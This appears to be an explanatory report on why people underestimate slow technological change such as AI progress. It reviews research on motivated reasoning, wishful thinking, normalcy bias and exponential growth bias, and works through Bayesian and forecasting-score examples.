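# Motivated disbelief in slow technological disruption and its effect on forecasts of AI

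## What motivated disbelief is, and what else makes people underestimate slow change

Motivated disbelief means giving something too low a probability because one does not want it to be true. For example, a smoker might find fault with every study linking smoking to lung cancer. The idea is part of the psychology of motivated reasoning, which studies how people's wishes affect their thinking, and in recent years people have applied it to forecasts of artificial intelligence (AI). Many people, including many experts, expected AI to improve more slowly than it did. One explanation is that they did not want a technology that might put them out of work, or do something worse, and so found reasons to think it would not arrive.

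That may be right, but a forecast that came out too low shows only that somebody made an error, and errors have many causes. People may never have seen the relevant evidence, may expect next year to look like this one, or may miscalculate how a quantity grows when it increases by a percentage. They can make all of these errors without wanting the forecast to be true. Estimating how much of the error about AI came from motive first requires knowing what errors each cause would produce on its own.

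### Motivated reasoning

Kunda (1990), in *The Case for Motivated Reasoning*, addressed an old dispute in social psychology. Early researchers had assumed that people believe what they want to believe. In the 1970s, critics replied that every experiment offered as proof could be explained without motives. For example, a student who attributes a good mark to talent and a bad one to luck may be protecting a flattering self-image. Or the student may have had mostly good marks before, which would make a bad one surprising and luck a sensible guess. Kunda tried to resolve the dispute by asking through what steps a wish could affect someone's reasoning.

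Kunda distinguished accuracy goals, where a person wants the correct conclusion, whatever it is, from directional goals, where a person wants a particular conclusion. Experimenters create accuracy goals by making mistakes matter more without making any one answer more attractive, for instance by telling subjects that they will have to justify their judgments to others. These subjects generally think harder. They rely less on first impressions, and their probability estimates depend less on the number they started from.

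The effort helps only people who know a better method. If they mistake a faulty method for the best one, trying harder can make their judgments worse. In one experiment Kunda describes, irrelevant details swayed subjects who expected to defend their predictions about a person more than they swayed other subjects. Compounding growth probably causes the same problem, since a sincere and diligent person can still use the wrong calculation.

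People have a directional goal when they want to reach a particular conclusion. Kunda argues that they try to build a case for it that would persuade a dispassionate observer, and accept the conclusion only if the case holds up. The bias arises because they search memory for facts and rules that favour the answer they want, and do not notice that a different wish would have brought different facts to mind. Someone who hopes to do well at university, for example, remembers past successes. Some experimental subjects also applied the law of large numbers more readily when it supported the conclusion they wanted.

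So people need reasons to sustain motivated disbelief. Someone who would rather not expect rapid progress in AI has plenty, since chatbots make silly mistakes and many promises about thinking machines in earlier decades came to nothing. But a person with no stake might give the same reasons, which makes it hard for an outsider to tell the two apart. Kunda also suggested that wanting a conclusion may only lead people to ask whether it is true, after which they look for confirming cases out of ordinary habit. People who expected the conclusion without wanting it would then go through the same steps and leave much the same traces. Kunda thought the evidence for directional reasoning was strong, but called the case for this mechanism "by no means ironclad".

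She reports a finding that suggests how the bias might be corrected. People stopped judging research whose conclusions they disliked more harshly when they were asked what they would have made of the same study with the opposite result, but not when they were told to be objective.

### Desirability bias and denial

Motivated disbelief is judging an unwanted outcome less likely than the evidence warrants. It is one half of desirability bias, the effect of wishes on forecasts. The other half is judging a wanted outcome more likely than the evidence warrants. Motivated disbelief is the less frequent half, according to *Not by desire alone*, a psychology paper on the bias. An earlier paper, *Wishful Thinking about the Future* (Krizan and Windschitl, 2009), treats wishes about the future separately from motivated reasoning in general, partly because forecasts, unlike most judgments, face a "moment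 of truth" when events prove them right or wrong.

People can become less optimistic when they know they will learn the result. They brace for disappointment and think more critically as the date approaches, and some fear jinxing the outcome. A person who dreads an outcome, such as the development of dangerous AI, may therefore overestimate its likelihood.

Krizan and Windschitl mainly warn that people can be too optimistic without their wishes being the cause. For example, people may underestimate their chance of catching a disease because nobody told them what makes a person vulnerable to it. A correlation between hopes and expectations doesn't prove that the hopes caused the expectations either. Voters tend to expect their preferred candidate to win, but what they know about the candidate may cause both the preference and the expectation, and some voters switch to whoever seems likely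 to win. Similarly, a lawyer who has watched a chatbot invent a court case may come to dislike AI and expect little of it, without the dislike having caused the low expectations.

The clean test is an experiment in which the researcher varies which outcome people want and then asks for their forecasts. Krizan and Windschitl found only 30 such experiments for a 2007 review and judged the direct evidence "at best, mixed". They also confine the term to outcomes that the forecaster cannot influence, so it doesn't cover an engineer who predicts the progress of their own laboratory's model.

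People who suspect a motive often call a belief "denial", but that is a stronger claim. The philosopher Bardon (2020), in *The Truth About Denial*, sets three conditions for it. The person has little reason to believe the claim, has met good reasons to doubt it, and holds it because of an emotional need, without which they would give it up. When there is no solid evidence either way, Bardon calls the belief wishful thinking instead. By that standard, a sceptical forecast of AI ten years ahead is seldom denial, because nobody has strong evidence about it, but a refusal to accept what present systems already do might be. The third condition is the useful one for research, because it can be tested by changing what the person wants and seeing whether the belief changes.

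### Normalcy bias

Normalcy bias, an idea from disaster research, means expecting things to go on as usual despite warning signs, whether or not one wishes them to. *Some Legal and Criminal Implications of Research Findings* (Quarantelli, 1988) summarises about three decades of field studies, most of them American. It reports that people take a distant explosion for a truck backfiring, and an earthquake shaking the house for heavy traffic or a gust of wind. Quarantelli adds that people also read any vagueness in a warning as hopefully as they can, which sounds more like wishful thinking. The two habits are easy to confuse, because a person may ignore a flood warning out of a strong wish for a quiet night or simply because they are used to quiet nights.

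Quarantelli reports that people stop discounting signs of danger when the signs persist and point to a threat that is personal, close and fairly certain. They then check with family and neighbours, and most of them act; passivity is very rare. *Human Response to Disasters* (1985), based on surveys in four Japanese communities, likewise found that people fit danger signs into their daily lives, and recommended repeated and consistent information.

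Yamori (2009), in *Revisiting the concept of normalcy bias*, argued that normalcy bias is weak when people face an alert and takes shape afterwards, as they try to make sense of what happened. However, Sawada, Kobayashi and colleagues (2026), in *Relationship Between Disaster Prevention Weather Information and Residents’ Awareness*, still name it as a significant barrier to protective action in Japanese rainstorms. Yamori's objection has some force for AI too, because once a technology has arrived, it is easy to describe everyone who doubted it as having ignored the signs. Quarantelli's evidence also comes mostly from sudden events such as earthquakes, floods and explosions, so applying it to a change that takes years is an analogy that needs its own evidence.

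### Exponential growth bias

Exponential growth bias in its plain form involves no motive. Stango and Zinman (2009), in *Exponential Growth Bias and Household Finance*, define it as the tendency to "linearize exponential functions when assessing them intuitively". A person with the bias treats growth by a constant percentage as if it were closer to growth by a constant amount, and so underestimates how large the quantity will become.

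Suppose the longest task an AI system can complete would take a skilled person one hour, and that this length doubles every six months. After two years, it will have doubled four times, to 16 hours. A forecaster who sees that it grew by half an hour in the last six months, and expects the same gain every six months, will predict only three hours. Forecasters can make this mistake whether they like or dislike AI.

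The economists Levy and Tasoff, in *Exponential-Growth Bias and Lifecycle Consumption*, put a number on degrees of the error. In their model each person has an accuracy, α, between 0 and 1. If a quantity grows at a rate i in each of T periods, the person expects it to multiply by

(1 + αi)ᵀ + (1 − α) × i × T

With α = 1 this is ordinary compounding, and with α = 0 it is simple interest, 1 + iT. In the example above, i is 1 (growth of 100% per half-year) and T is 4, so a person with α = 1 expects a 16-fold increase and a person with α = 0 expects a 5-fold increase. The straight-line forecaster underestimated growth even more, because they carried forward the previous half-year's gain, which was half the size of the next one. Levy and Tasoff estimated α for a representative sample of Americans, whom they paid for accurate answers. About a third had an α of 0, and the median was 0.6, which in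 the example gives roughly an 8-fold increase, half the true figure.

When T is 1, the formula reduces to 1 + i for every value of α, so people with the bias predict the next period correctly and make errors only over longer periods. Someone can follow a technology closely, predict each coming half-year well enough, and still be far off about the decade.

People can give low forecasts without having this bias. Someone who answers 4-fold because they expect the doubling to stop after a year may be right, since growth curves do flatten. A person shows the bias only if they accept the growth rate and still get the total wrong. The wording of the question also affects the answers. *Intuition and exponential growth* (Schonger and Sele, 2021) found that Swiss students underestimated an epidemic less often when they learned its doubling time instead of its daily growth rate.

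### Why slow onset matters

A slow-onset change builds up over months or years, with no single moment that forces people to notice it. The evidence for it stays ambiguous for a long time, and a motivated reasoner can use that ambiguity to believe what they prefer. In *Anticipatory Anxiety and Wishful Thinking*, Engelmann, Lebreton and colleagues (2024) found more wishful thinking when evidence was more ambiguous, in laboratory tasks where the unwelcome outcome was a mild electric shock or a loss of money.

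With slow change, there is also no particular day when people have to respond. People evacuate when a danger is personal, close and fairly certain, but a gradual change may not meet all of those conditions until it is far advanced. Nobody will be embarrassed this year by a wrong forecast about 2040, so the prospect of being wrong does little to restrain wishful thinking.

People also underestimate slow change because they get used to each step. Someone who compares this year's system only with last year's sees a moderate improvement every time and may never compare it with the one from five years ago. In the doubling example, someone who makes a new straight-line forecast every six months expects 1.5 times the present level and gets 2 times. Each forecast is a quarter too low. The forecaster could attribute any one miss to chance, but should notice that every forecast is too low.

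### Scoring a forecast

Finding misses of that kind requires forecasts recorded as numbers. A probability forecast gives an event a number between 0 and 1. For example, a forecaster might give a probability of 0.2, or 20%, that an AI system passes a certain examination by the end of next year. In a forecasting tournament, many people forecast many questions, and the organisers score the forecasts once the outcomes are known. A common measure is the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not), averaged over the questions. Lower scores are better.

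Suppose Ana gives the system a 20% chance of passing the examination, Ben gives it 70%, and it passes. Ana scores (0.2 − 1)² = 0.64 and Ben scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09. Had the system failed, Ana would have scored 0.04 and Ben 0.49. Someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25 whatever happens.

Because the errors are squared, forecasters get the best expected score by stating the probability they believe. If Ben believes 70% and says so, his expected score is 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. If he lowers his answer to 40% because he dislikes the thought of the system passing, his expected score is 0.30, and if he raises it to 90%, it is 0.25. A tournament with this rule therefore gives people an accuracy goal in Kunda's sense, but it does not give them a method for making accurate forecasts if they lack one.

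A single bad score means little, since events with a 20% chance happen one time in five. If Ana gives 20% on fifty questions and thirty of the events occur, her forecasts are too low, but we can't tell why from the scores. She could have the same record because she feared the systems, expected life to go on as usual, or assumed that accelerating growth would be linear.

Superforecasters are people chosen for their top records in earlier forecasting tournaments. The psychologist Philip Tetlock's team first gave the name to its best scorers in contests that the American intelligence community funded in the early 2010s. They make a useful comparison group because their general forecasting skill is documented, but their records were mostly on geopolitical questions, and skill at those may not carry over to AI.

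### Telling the causes apart

Separating the causes requires looking at who makes errors and what reduces them. People who hope for rapid progress are especially informative. If wishes drive the errors, these people should overestimate AI progress, while those who fear it should underestimate it. If the cause is normalcy bias or bad arithmetic, both groups should underestimate it.

Paying people for accuracy doesn't reliably show whether a bias is motivated. Engelmann and colleagues found that higher rewards reduced wishful thinking only in a task where extra effort could sharpen the evidence, so a bias that survives payment may still come from a wish. Wishes can also combine with errors in reasoning. Kunda's subjects used the statistical rule that suited them, and a person who would like AI to slow down may project its progress as a straight line for the same reason. Presenting the numbers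 more clearly could then remove an error that a wish had helped to produce.

The entries below for desirability bias and exponential growth bias have some experimental support, but those for normalcy bias and missing information are mostly inferences from the definitions.

| Cause | Who errs | Direction | Does pay for accuracy help? | Does a change in what people want help? | Does better presentation help? |
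|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Desirability bias (including motivated disbelief) | People who care about the outcome | Towards what they want: too low for feared change, too high for hoped-for change | Only where effort can sharpen the evidence (Engelmann and colleagues) | Yes; this is the defining test | Partly, by leaving less ambiguity |
| Normalcy bias | Most people, whatever they want | Towards no change, welcome or unwelcome | Uncertain | No | Probably, if warnings are repeated and consistent (*Human Response to Disasters*) |
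| Exponential growth bias | Anyone who neglects compounding, enthusiasts included | Too low for anything that grows by a percentage | Not much; paid respondents still erred (Levy and Tasoff) | No | Yes for doubling times (Schonger and Sele); no for a simple graph (Levy and Tasoff) |
| Missing information | People who have not met the evidence | Either way | Yes, if they can look it up | No | Yes, if the numbers are new to them |

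## Theory and laboratory experiments: when fear or hope changes what people expect

To distinguish wishful doubt from honest doubt, economists start with Bayes' rule, which gives the correct way to revise a probability when new evidence comes in, and add a term for what the person wants to be true.

The rule is easiest to apply to odds, meaning the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false. A probability of 20% corresponds to odds of 0.2/0.8, or 0.25. To revise them, one multiplies by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of seeing the evidence if the claim is true divided by the probability of seeing it if the claim is false. Logarithms turn the multiplication into a sum, and Thaler (2022), in *The Fake News Effect*, adds the motive to that sum:

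log-odds after = log-odds before + log(likelihood ratio) + φ × m

The number m is how much more the person wants the claim to be true than false, so it is negative for an unwelcome claim. φ (phi) is how strongly wishes affect the person's reasoning. When φ is 0, the last term disappears and Bayes' rule remains. When φ is above 0, the person treats the wish as another piece of evidence.

### Four lawyers and one forecast

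Suppose four lawyers are wondering whether AI systems will do most contract drafting within five years. They read a company's report that its system drafts contracts as well as a junior lawyer. Such a report is six times as probable if the claim is true as if it is false.

Clara initially gives the claim a 20% chance and takes the report at face value, with a likelihood ratio of 6. Her odds rise from 0.25 to 0.25 × 6 = 1.5, a probability of 60%. Dan starts at 20% too and reads the report the same way, but his dread of the result counts as a contrary signal with a ratio of 1/3. His odds are 0.25 × 6 × 1/3 = 0.5, or 33%. Eva also starts at 20% and has no feelings about the result, but she thinks companies exaggerate, so she uses a ratio of 2 instead of 6. Her odds are 0.25 × 2 = 0.5, also 33%. Felix trusts the report but initially gave the claim about an 8% chance, so he reaches 33% too.

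The table adds two cases. In one, the company publishes a second, independent report that is just as favourable. In the other, the company publishes only one report and admits in it that the system failed. This evidence has a ratio of 1/6 (1/2 for Eva).

| Reader | Before any report | After one favourable report | After two favourable reports | After one report of failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clara, who trusts the company | 20% | 60% | 90% | 4% |
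| Dan, who dreads the result | 20% | 33% | 50% | 1% |
| Eva, who distrusts the company | 20% | 33% | 50% | 11% |
| Felix, who doubted from the start | 8% | 33% | 75% | 1% |

Dan, Eva and Felix give the same forecast after one favourable report, but only Dan's came from dread. Eva and Felix may have reasoned soundly, because companies prefer to publish their best results.

More evidence only partly solves the problem. A second favourable report moves Felix well above Dan, because in Thaler's model Dan's wish affects how he reads each new report, while Felix's low starting point counts only once. But Eva still matches Dan. A report of failure separates them, since Eva distrusts the company whatever it reports and Dan readily believes the bad result. But Eva might reasonably discount only the company's boasts, because a company has little reason to invent failures. Her estimate would then fall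 to 4%, and an outsider who did not know the exact ratios could easily mistake her for Dan. Druckman and McGrath have raised the same difficulty about research on climate scepticism.

The motive term is also hard to place in the model. Qiao (2026) notes in *Biased Agents, Extreme Beliefs* that the final belief is the same whether one attaches the term to the evidence or to the starting belief. That is why Dan and Felix match in the table after any single report. Researchers therefore cannot identify a motive from final beliefs alone. They need to remove the other terms, or change what people want while holding everything else fixed.

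### Judging a message that carries no information

Thaler asked Americans factual questions with numerical answers, such as the rate of murder and manslaughter in 2016, at the end of Barack Obama's presidency. Participants learned that the rate in 2008 was 54 per million, then gave a guess that they thought was equally likely to be too high or too low. This guess is the median of their beliefs, and the payment rule rewarded them for reporting it truthfully.

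A computer then picked one of two sources at random, and participants did not know which. "True News" always sent a true message and "Fake News" always sent a false one. The message stated only that the answer was greater than their guess or that it was less. Participants then rated the chance that the message came from True News, on a scale from 0/10 to 10/10, and earned more for accurate ratings.

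Suppose a participant guesses 60, which means they think the answer is equally likely to be above or below 60. True News would send "greater" if the answer is above 60, and Fake News would send it if the answer is below 60. The participant should therefore consider the message equally probable from either source, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and its logarithm is 0. Participants' earlier opinions about crime make no difference, because they are already part of the guess. General distrust makes no difference either, because someone who expects Fake News most of the time should give both messages a low rating. If people nevertheless rate the welcome message higher than the unwelcome one, only the term for motive can explain it.

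Thaler analysed answers from 987 people who passed his attention checks. On nine political topics, including crime, gun laws and climate change, they rated messages that suited their party 9 percentage points more likely to be true than messages that did not. The gap was statistically clear on eight of the nine topics and wider among stronger partisans. Ratings of messages on neutral questions, such as the latitude of the centre of the United States, fell in between. Participants also trusted false political messages 6 points more than true ones, because a false message always pushed them further in the direction they were already wrong. Thaler repeated the experiment a year later with new participants and got the same main result.

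Participants might have reported guesses that favored their party without believing them. To check, Thaler let half of them guess again after the message. They changed their guesses more readily when the message suited their party, which they would have had no reason to do if they had only been showing support for it. He could not fully rule out that the first guesses were hasty and the second ones closer to what people really thought. But participants spent about the same time on welcome messages (14.6 seconds) as on unwelcome ones (14.8 seconds).

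A gap of 9 points is much smaller than Dan's bias. The average rating was 57%, so the gap is roughly the difference between 62% and 53%. In odds, welcome and unwelcome messages differ by a factor of about 1.45, or about 1.2 in each direction. If Dan's dread shifted his odds by a factor of 1.2 instead of 3, his forecast would be 56%, compared with Clara's 60%. But if he discounted each of six reports by a factor of 1.2, the combined factor would be about 3. Slow change produces many such reports, so a small bias in reading each one could matter. Thaler's experiment does not show whether the bias builds up over repeated messages, because each participant received only one message on each topic.

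### Which wishes matter

The political result does not show whether every wish affects belief. Thaler (2022), in *Good News Is Not a Sufficient Condition for Motivated Reasoning*, tested this with the same method on topics where nearly everyone hopes for the same answer, such as infant mortality, global poverty, and how many children with leukaemia survive for five years. For the leukaemia question, "greater than your guess" was good news and "less than your guess" was bad news. About 1,500 people rated nearly 5,700 messages.

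Participants rated good news 0.2 points less likely to be true than bad news, with a standard error of 0.7, so there was no detectable effect. In the same research, messages that suited people's party got ratings 5.3 points higher, and messages that they had done better than expected on a quiz got ratings 8.5 points higher. The good-news estimate is precise enough to rule out an effect even a third as large as the political one. Thaler also found no sign that optimists and pessimists had cancelled each other out. People whose first guesses were too optimistic did not favour good news, and those whose guesses were too pessimistic did not favour bad news.

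In a separate survey, most people expected good news of this kind to make others happier but not to distort their judgment. Thaler concludes that feeling better is not enough to bias belief, and that something else must be at stake, such as a person's identity, self-image or own prospects. So a general wish for AI to turn out well may do little to anyone's forecast. A lawyer's fear for their career, or a critic's reputation for having called AI a fad, is a more plausible source of bias.

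Experiments with threats to the participants themselves fit that reading. Engelmann and colleagues showed 60 people in an Amsterdam laboratory a striped pattern for about a seventh of a second and asked whether the stripes leaned left or right. Before each trial, participants learned which direction was dangerous. If the stripes leaned that way, they had a one in three chance of a mild electric shock within the next eight seconds, whatever they answered. The dangerous direction changed between trials, so a habit of choosing "left" could not affect the results. Participants earned money for accurate answers. They identified 72.3% of the safe patterns correctly and 68.6% of the dangerous ones.

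Three further online experiments replaced the shock with a loss of money. The gaps were about 17, 4 and 8 points. Averaged over all four experiments, people were right about 78.1% of the patterns that were not linked to a shock or loss and 69.8% of those that were.

Two findings count against the explanation that a threat simply rattles people and makes them careless. If it did, accuracy would be highest in trials where no loss was possible, but it was between the two other figures. The effect would also be largest on easy patterns, where people know that they have seen the dangerous one, but the researchers found the reverse. With shocks, the gap was about 2.4 points on the easiest patterns and 8 on the hardest.

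Paying more for correct answers made people slower and, by their own account, more attentive, but it did not reduce the bias overall. The exception was a task in which they had up to 40 seconds to judge whether most of 100 dots were red or blue. Higher pay reduced the bias among participants who counted the dots at least some of the time. Those who always counted were right 88% of the time and had little bias left. Threatening people with a loss of £5 rather than 10 pence did not significantly increase the bias. The researchers suggest that people deceive themselves freely up to a limit that depends on how ambiguous the evidence is.

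A fifth experiment, with 600 people, compared fear with hope. One group started with £16 and lost 50 pence whenever a certain pattern appeared. The other started with nothing and gained 50 pence each time. The possible final sums were the same for both groups. Fear of losing produced a bias of about 14 points, but hope of gaining produced no wishful thinking, and people were about 5 points less likely to recognise the pattern that paid. Some may have been hedging, to earn the bonus for a correct answer if the gain did not come.

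If only fear distorts judgment, people who hope for rapid AI progress could forecast it accurately while people who fear it underestimate it. The first group's accuracy would not show that the second had made an honest mistake. The result is hard to reconcile with the view in *Not by desire alone* that motivated disbelief is the less frequent half of desirability bias, and it came from a single design with small sums of money.

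### Predictions and probabilities

People in these experiments judged something they had just seen, but forecasters judge something that has not happened yet. Krizan and Windschitl (2007), in *The Influence of Outcome Desirability on Optimism*, reviewed experiments on forecasts, most of which used games of chance. In the oldest, from 1951, before drawing from packs of cards with known proportions of picture cards, children said whether they expected to get one. When a tenth of the cards were pictures, almost half of the children expected one if it would win them a point, and none did if it would lose them a point.

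Adults were less extreme, but they too tended to predict the card they wanted. Krizan and Windschitl combined 12 samples, totaling 841 people, and found that the odds of predicting a wanted outcome were 2.26 times the odds of predicting an unwanted one. For example, 60% of people might predict a card when it wins them money and 40% when it loses them money.

The effect vanished when people gave the probability of an outcome instead of predicting whether it would happen. Over nine samples, with 286 people, the difference between wanted and unwanted outcomes was 0.01 standard deviations, and half of the individual results pointed towards pessimism. Someone who knows that half the cards in a pack are pictures can give the probability of drawing one as 50%. If asked to predict whether the next card will be a picture, the same person has no reason to favour either answer and may pick the outcome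 they like. Windschitl, Smith and colleagues (2010), in *The desirability bias in predictions*, ran five experiments that supported this account, which they call biased guessing. It also fits a pattern in the review, where the effect was largest for cards with a 50% chance, though that trend was not statistically significant.

A yes-or-no poll question, such as whether AI will do most contract drafting by 2030, makes it easy for people who are unsure to answer with what they wish were true. Forecasters in a tournament give probabilities, which leaves less room for biased guessing, so tournament results should be less vulnerable to this bias. A yes-or-no poll may also make people seem more biased than they are.

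But unlike people guessing at a deck of cards with known proportions, forecasters of AI may have no obvious number to fall back on. Only seven experiments in the review used more natural events such as competitions. In the five that reported enough detail, wishes raised stated probabilities by an average of 0.20 standard deviations, a small effect, and individual results ranged from a strong effect to a slight reversal. In two of the experiments, people newly assigned to teams rated their own player's chance at darts 3 to 10 percentage points higher than the opposing team rated it.

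In one experiment, participants stood to win $15 if a particular contestant came first in a dot-estimating contest. They became more optimistic about that contestant only after learning the result of the opening round. As Kunda's account would predict, people seem to need some evidence before they can believe what they prefer. However, Krizan and Windschitl also ran an experiment in which people were too optimistic about a teammate's chances on easy trivia categories, such as fast-food chains, and too pessimistic on hard ones, such as baroque music. Wanting the teammate to win cannot explain both errors.

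Engelmann and colleagues suggest that earlier evidence was mixed because almost all of the older laboratory experiments gave people something to hope for and nothing to fear. If anxiety drives most wishful thinking, those experiments would have missed most of it.

### Choosing a convenient explanation

People rarely agree on what new evidence about AI means. If a system gets a high score on a difficult exam, it may have become more capable, or its training data may have included the questions. Qiao studied how wishes affect people's reasoning when they have two such explanations, and distinguished two ways of handling them. Some people weigh both explanations and average the results, as Bayes' rule requires. Others pick the explanation that fits the evidence best and then reason as if it were certainly true.

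Suppose someone thinks fast and slow progress in AI are equally likely. If an exam measures an AI system's ability, the probability of a high score is 80% when progress is fast and 20% when it is slow, which averages to 50%. If the system has already seen the questions, the probability is 45% either way. The first explanation therefore fits a high score slightly better.

A person who picks the best-fitting explanation chooses the first and concludes that fast progress is 80% likely. Someone who initially thought the explanations equally likely and averages across them puts the chance at 66%.

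Now suppose that both people would prefer slow progress, and that this preference multiplies the weight they give it by 1.5. The person who averages drops from 66% to 56%. For the other person, the explanation that the test questions leaked now seems to fit better, at 0.56 against 0.55, so he switches to it and drops from 80% to 40%. Had he kept the first explanation, he would have dropped only to 73%, so most of his change of mind comes from the switch. He could defend the switch by pointing out, correctly, that test questions do sometimes leak.

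Qiao tested the idea with coloured balls. A computer chose one of two carts and one of two urns, X or Y. The two carts held urns with different mixtures of purple and orange balls. Participants saw the colour of one ball, without knowing which cart it came from, and estimated the probability that the computer had chosen urn X. In one block of trials they earned the same whichever urn it was. In the other they earned more if it was X, which gave them a reason to hope for X without changing what the ball's colour implied about the urn.

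Hoping for X raised its stated probability by 1.7 points on average. Using only answers from the block in which participants had nothing to hope for, Qiao classified more than 60% of them as averaging the two explanations. Their shift was 0.5 points, compared with 8.4 points among the 17% who relied on the best-fitting explanation. Under a different statistical assumption, the best-fit group grew to about a third of participants, and the difference between the groups remained. Qiao also predicted larger shifts when the two explanations fitted about equally well, and the results were in that direction but not statistically significant. A small average shift can therefore hide a larger bias in a minority. The same may be true of forecasters, in which case those who have a single favourite explanation for every new result are the most likely to be biased.

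### What laboratory results can and cannot show about AI forecasts

These experiments can show that a wish causes a belief. When the experimenter randomly assigns which pattern brings a shock or which urn pays more, differences in knowledge, trust and starting belief cannot explain the result. Some researchers have begun running similar experiments on beliefs about AI.

The size of the effect in Engelmann and colleagues' experiments ranged from 4 points to 17 depending on the task and the threat, and they warn that their figures are unlikely to predict the effect in any particular application. Their participants spent a few seconds on each judgment and had pennies or pounds at stake. A lawyer thinking about the next ten years has a livelihood at stake, but also has time to check the evidence and colleagues to argue with.

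Experiments disagree about how wishful thinking depends on two conditions that matter especially for slow change, the delay before people learn the truth and the ambiguity of the evidence. In an experiment by Drobner (2022), described in Qiao's review of recent work, people leaned towards good news when they expected no immediate answer, but not when they expected one at once. That would make long-range forecasts more vulnerable to wishful thinking, yet the participants who feared a shock were biased even though they would know the outcome within eight seconds. Vague evidence increased wishful thinking in the shock and loss experiments. But in a 2025 experiment by Hu and Papadokonstantaki on people's beliefs about themselves, also reported by Qiao, the bias was strongest when people knew how accurate their feedback was and absent when its accuracy was ambiguous.

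Experimenters also choose what information people see, whereas in ordinary life other people choose it, often with an audience in mind. Thaler (2023), in *The Supply of Motivated Beliefs*, paid some participants according to how truthful other people rated their messages. These participants sent false messages 7.3 percentage points more often than those without the incentive, an increase of about a third. They did so mainly when the truth was unwelcome to the recipient's political party, and recipients did not trust them any less. Somebody could therefore reason well but still underestimate AI because writers and commentators had catered to other readers' wishes, and would seem merely uninformed in a survey.

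A study of football fans more closely resembles forecasting over time. In *Hope Over Experience*, Massey and colleagues (2011) collected predictions from fans of American professional teams in every week of the 2008 season and gave them incentives to be accurate. The fans thought the results they wanted were more likely than those they did not want, and were as optimistic after four months of feedback as after four weeks. The researchers could not assign people to teams at random, so they relied on four tests and many statistical controls to argue that the fans' wishes caused the optimism. This is weaker causal evidence than the shock experiments provide, but it suggests that wishful forecasts can survive months of regular correction.

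## Climate change: survey experiments on why people doubt it

Scientists agree almost unanimously that human activity caused the recent warming of the climate, so researchers can measure doubt about it as an error, whereas they can seldom do so with doubt about a forecast of AI. In a 2019 survey by the Pew Research Center, 30% of American adults said that humans play only a partial role in climate change, and 20% said that humans play a minor role or none.

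Climate change is also slow and unwelcome, so motivated disbelief is an obvious possible explanation for doubt about it. People may doubt it because they dislike the proposed remedies, want to agree with their friends and party, or want to feel better about the flights they take. Researchers have tested each of these motives separately.

### Disliking the remedy

Campbell and Kay (2014), in *Solution Aversion*, suggested that people sometimes doubt a problem because they dislike the proposed solutions. In one experiment, Republicans and Democrats read a statement that global temperatures would rise by 3.2 degrees in the 21st century, followed by a policy response. Some read about a carbon tax or another form of government regulation, which Republicans generally oppose. Others read about a free-market policy, such as innovation in green technology.

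Participants read the same forecast of rising temperatures, paired with either a free-market policy or regulation. Duke University, where both researchers worked, reported in *Denying Problems When We Don’t Like the Solutions* (2014) that 55% of Republicans who read about the free-market policy thought temperatures would rise at least as much as forecast, compared with 22% of those who read about regulation. Democrats' answers did not depend on the policy.

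People on the left reacted similarly to a different problem. When the proposed solution to violent home break-ins was looser gun laws, people who favoured gun control were more likely to downplay how often break-ins happen.

These effects are large, but the samples were small, with 120 to 188 participants in each experiment. If 40 Republicans read each version of the climate statement, the 33-point gap would have a margin of error of about ±20 points. The researchers asked for larger samples.

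Readers may also have used the policy to guess who wrote the statement. A forecast paired with a carbon tax seems to come from someone who wants the tax, so a Republican who distrusts such people has a reason to discount it. Others may have believed the forecast but said they didn't, to express opposition to the tax.

### Why knowledge does not close the gap

Kahan, Peters and colleagues (2012), in *The polarizing impact of science literacy and numeracy*, tested whether people who understand more science worry more about climate change. They should, if people doubt it only because the science is hard. The study asked 1,540 American adults to rate the risk from climate change from 0 (none) to 10 (extreme), answer basic science questions, such as whether electrons are smaller than atoms, and solve fourteen mathematical word problems.

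The researchers also sorted people by their values. "Hierarchical individualists" respect social rank and dislike interference with business, while "egalitarian communitarians" want less inequality and more collective action. The researchers expected hierarchical individualists to doubt environmental risks because accepting them would justify restrictions on industry. This explanation is close to Campbell and Kay's idea.

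Hierarchical individualists rated the risk of climate change 3.15 on average, and egalitarian communitarians rated it 7.4. The gap was wider among people with higher scores in science and mathematics. Egalitarian communitarians with higher scores worried slightly more (a correlation of 0.08, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one), while hierarchical individualists with higher scores worried slightly less (−0.12). The two groups also disagreed more about nuclear power among people with higher scores.

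Kahan and colleagues suggest that people gain little from being right about the climate and a lot from agreeing with their peers. One person's opinion has no effect on global temperatures, but an oil refinery worker in Oklahoma City who expresses worry about climate change might lose friends at work. On this account, people who reason well are better at finding arguments for their group's position. This fits Kunda's view that people need reasons before they can believe what they prefer. The researchers called their interpretation provisional and wanted experiments to test it.

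The correlations are very small. A correlation of −0.12 accounts for about 1.4% of the variation in worry among hierarchical individualists, so the firmer finding is that greater knowledge did not close the gap of about four points. People who score well on science tests may also read more news from sources that suit their politics. A risk rating is also partly a value judgment, since two people who expect the same warming may disagree about how bad it would be.

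Not knowing what scientists think is a poor explanation for doubt about climate change, at least among strong partisans. *Motivated Reasoning and Political Polarization in Opinions about Extreme Weather* (Bayes, Druckman and Molden, 2026) cites a 2018 study by Pasek in which 72% of strong Republicans recognised that scientists believe humans are causing climate change, but only 36% believed it themselves.

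### Dislike or distrust

They may have rejected it because they disliked the conclusion or because they did not trust the scientists. In *The Evidence for Motivated Reasoning in Climate Change Preference Formation*, Druckman and McGrath (2018) argued that most of the evidence fits both explanations. A sceptic who believes an article calling warming a hoax, but not a scientific report, may be protecting an opinion, much like Dan, the fearful lawyer. Or the sceptic may trust the article's writer more than scientists, much as Eva distrusted the company.

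Druckman and McGrath applied this argument to results that other researchers had offered as proof of motivated reasoning. People who were certain about global warming later chose less conservative media, perhaps because they wanted their opinion confirmed or because they thought conservative media unreliable. In another experiment, a message about the scientific consensus persuaded Democrats and less knowledgeable Republicans, but not knowledgeable Republicans, who may simply have had little trust in climate scientists.

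A message that backfires doesn't prove that disbelief is motivated. In an experiment by Zhou, Republicans read one of eight arguments for government action on climate change, each from a former Republican or Democratic congressman. None of the arguments raised support and three lowered it. Readers may have thought of counterarguments to protect their opinion. But it may also be sensible to do the opposite of what a knowledgeable person with opposing interests advises.

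Sincere people can also end up wrong by updating on bad evidence. After watching a video that promoted a climate conspiracy theory, both liberals and conservatives became less likely to believe in the scientific consensus.

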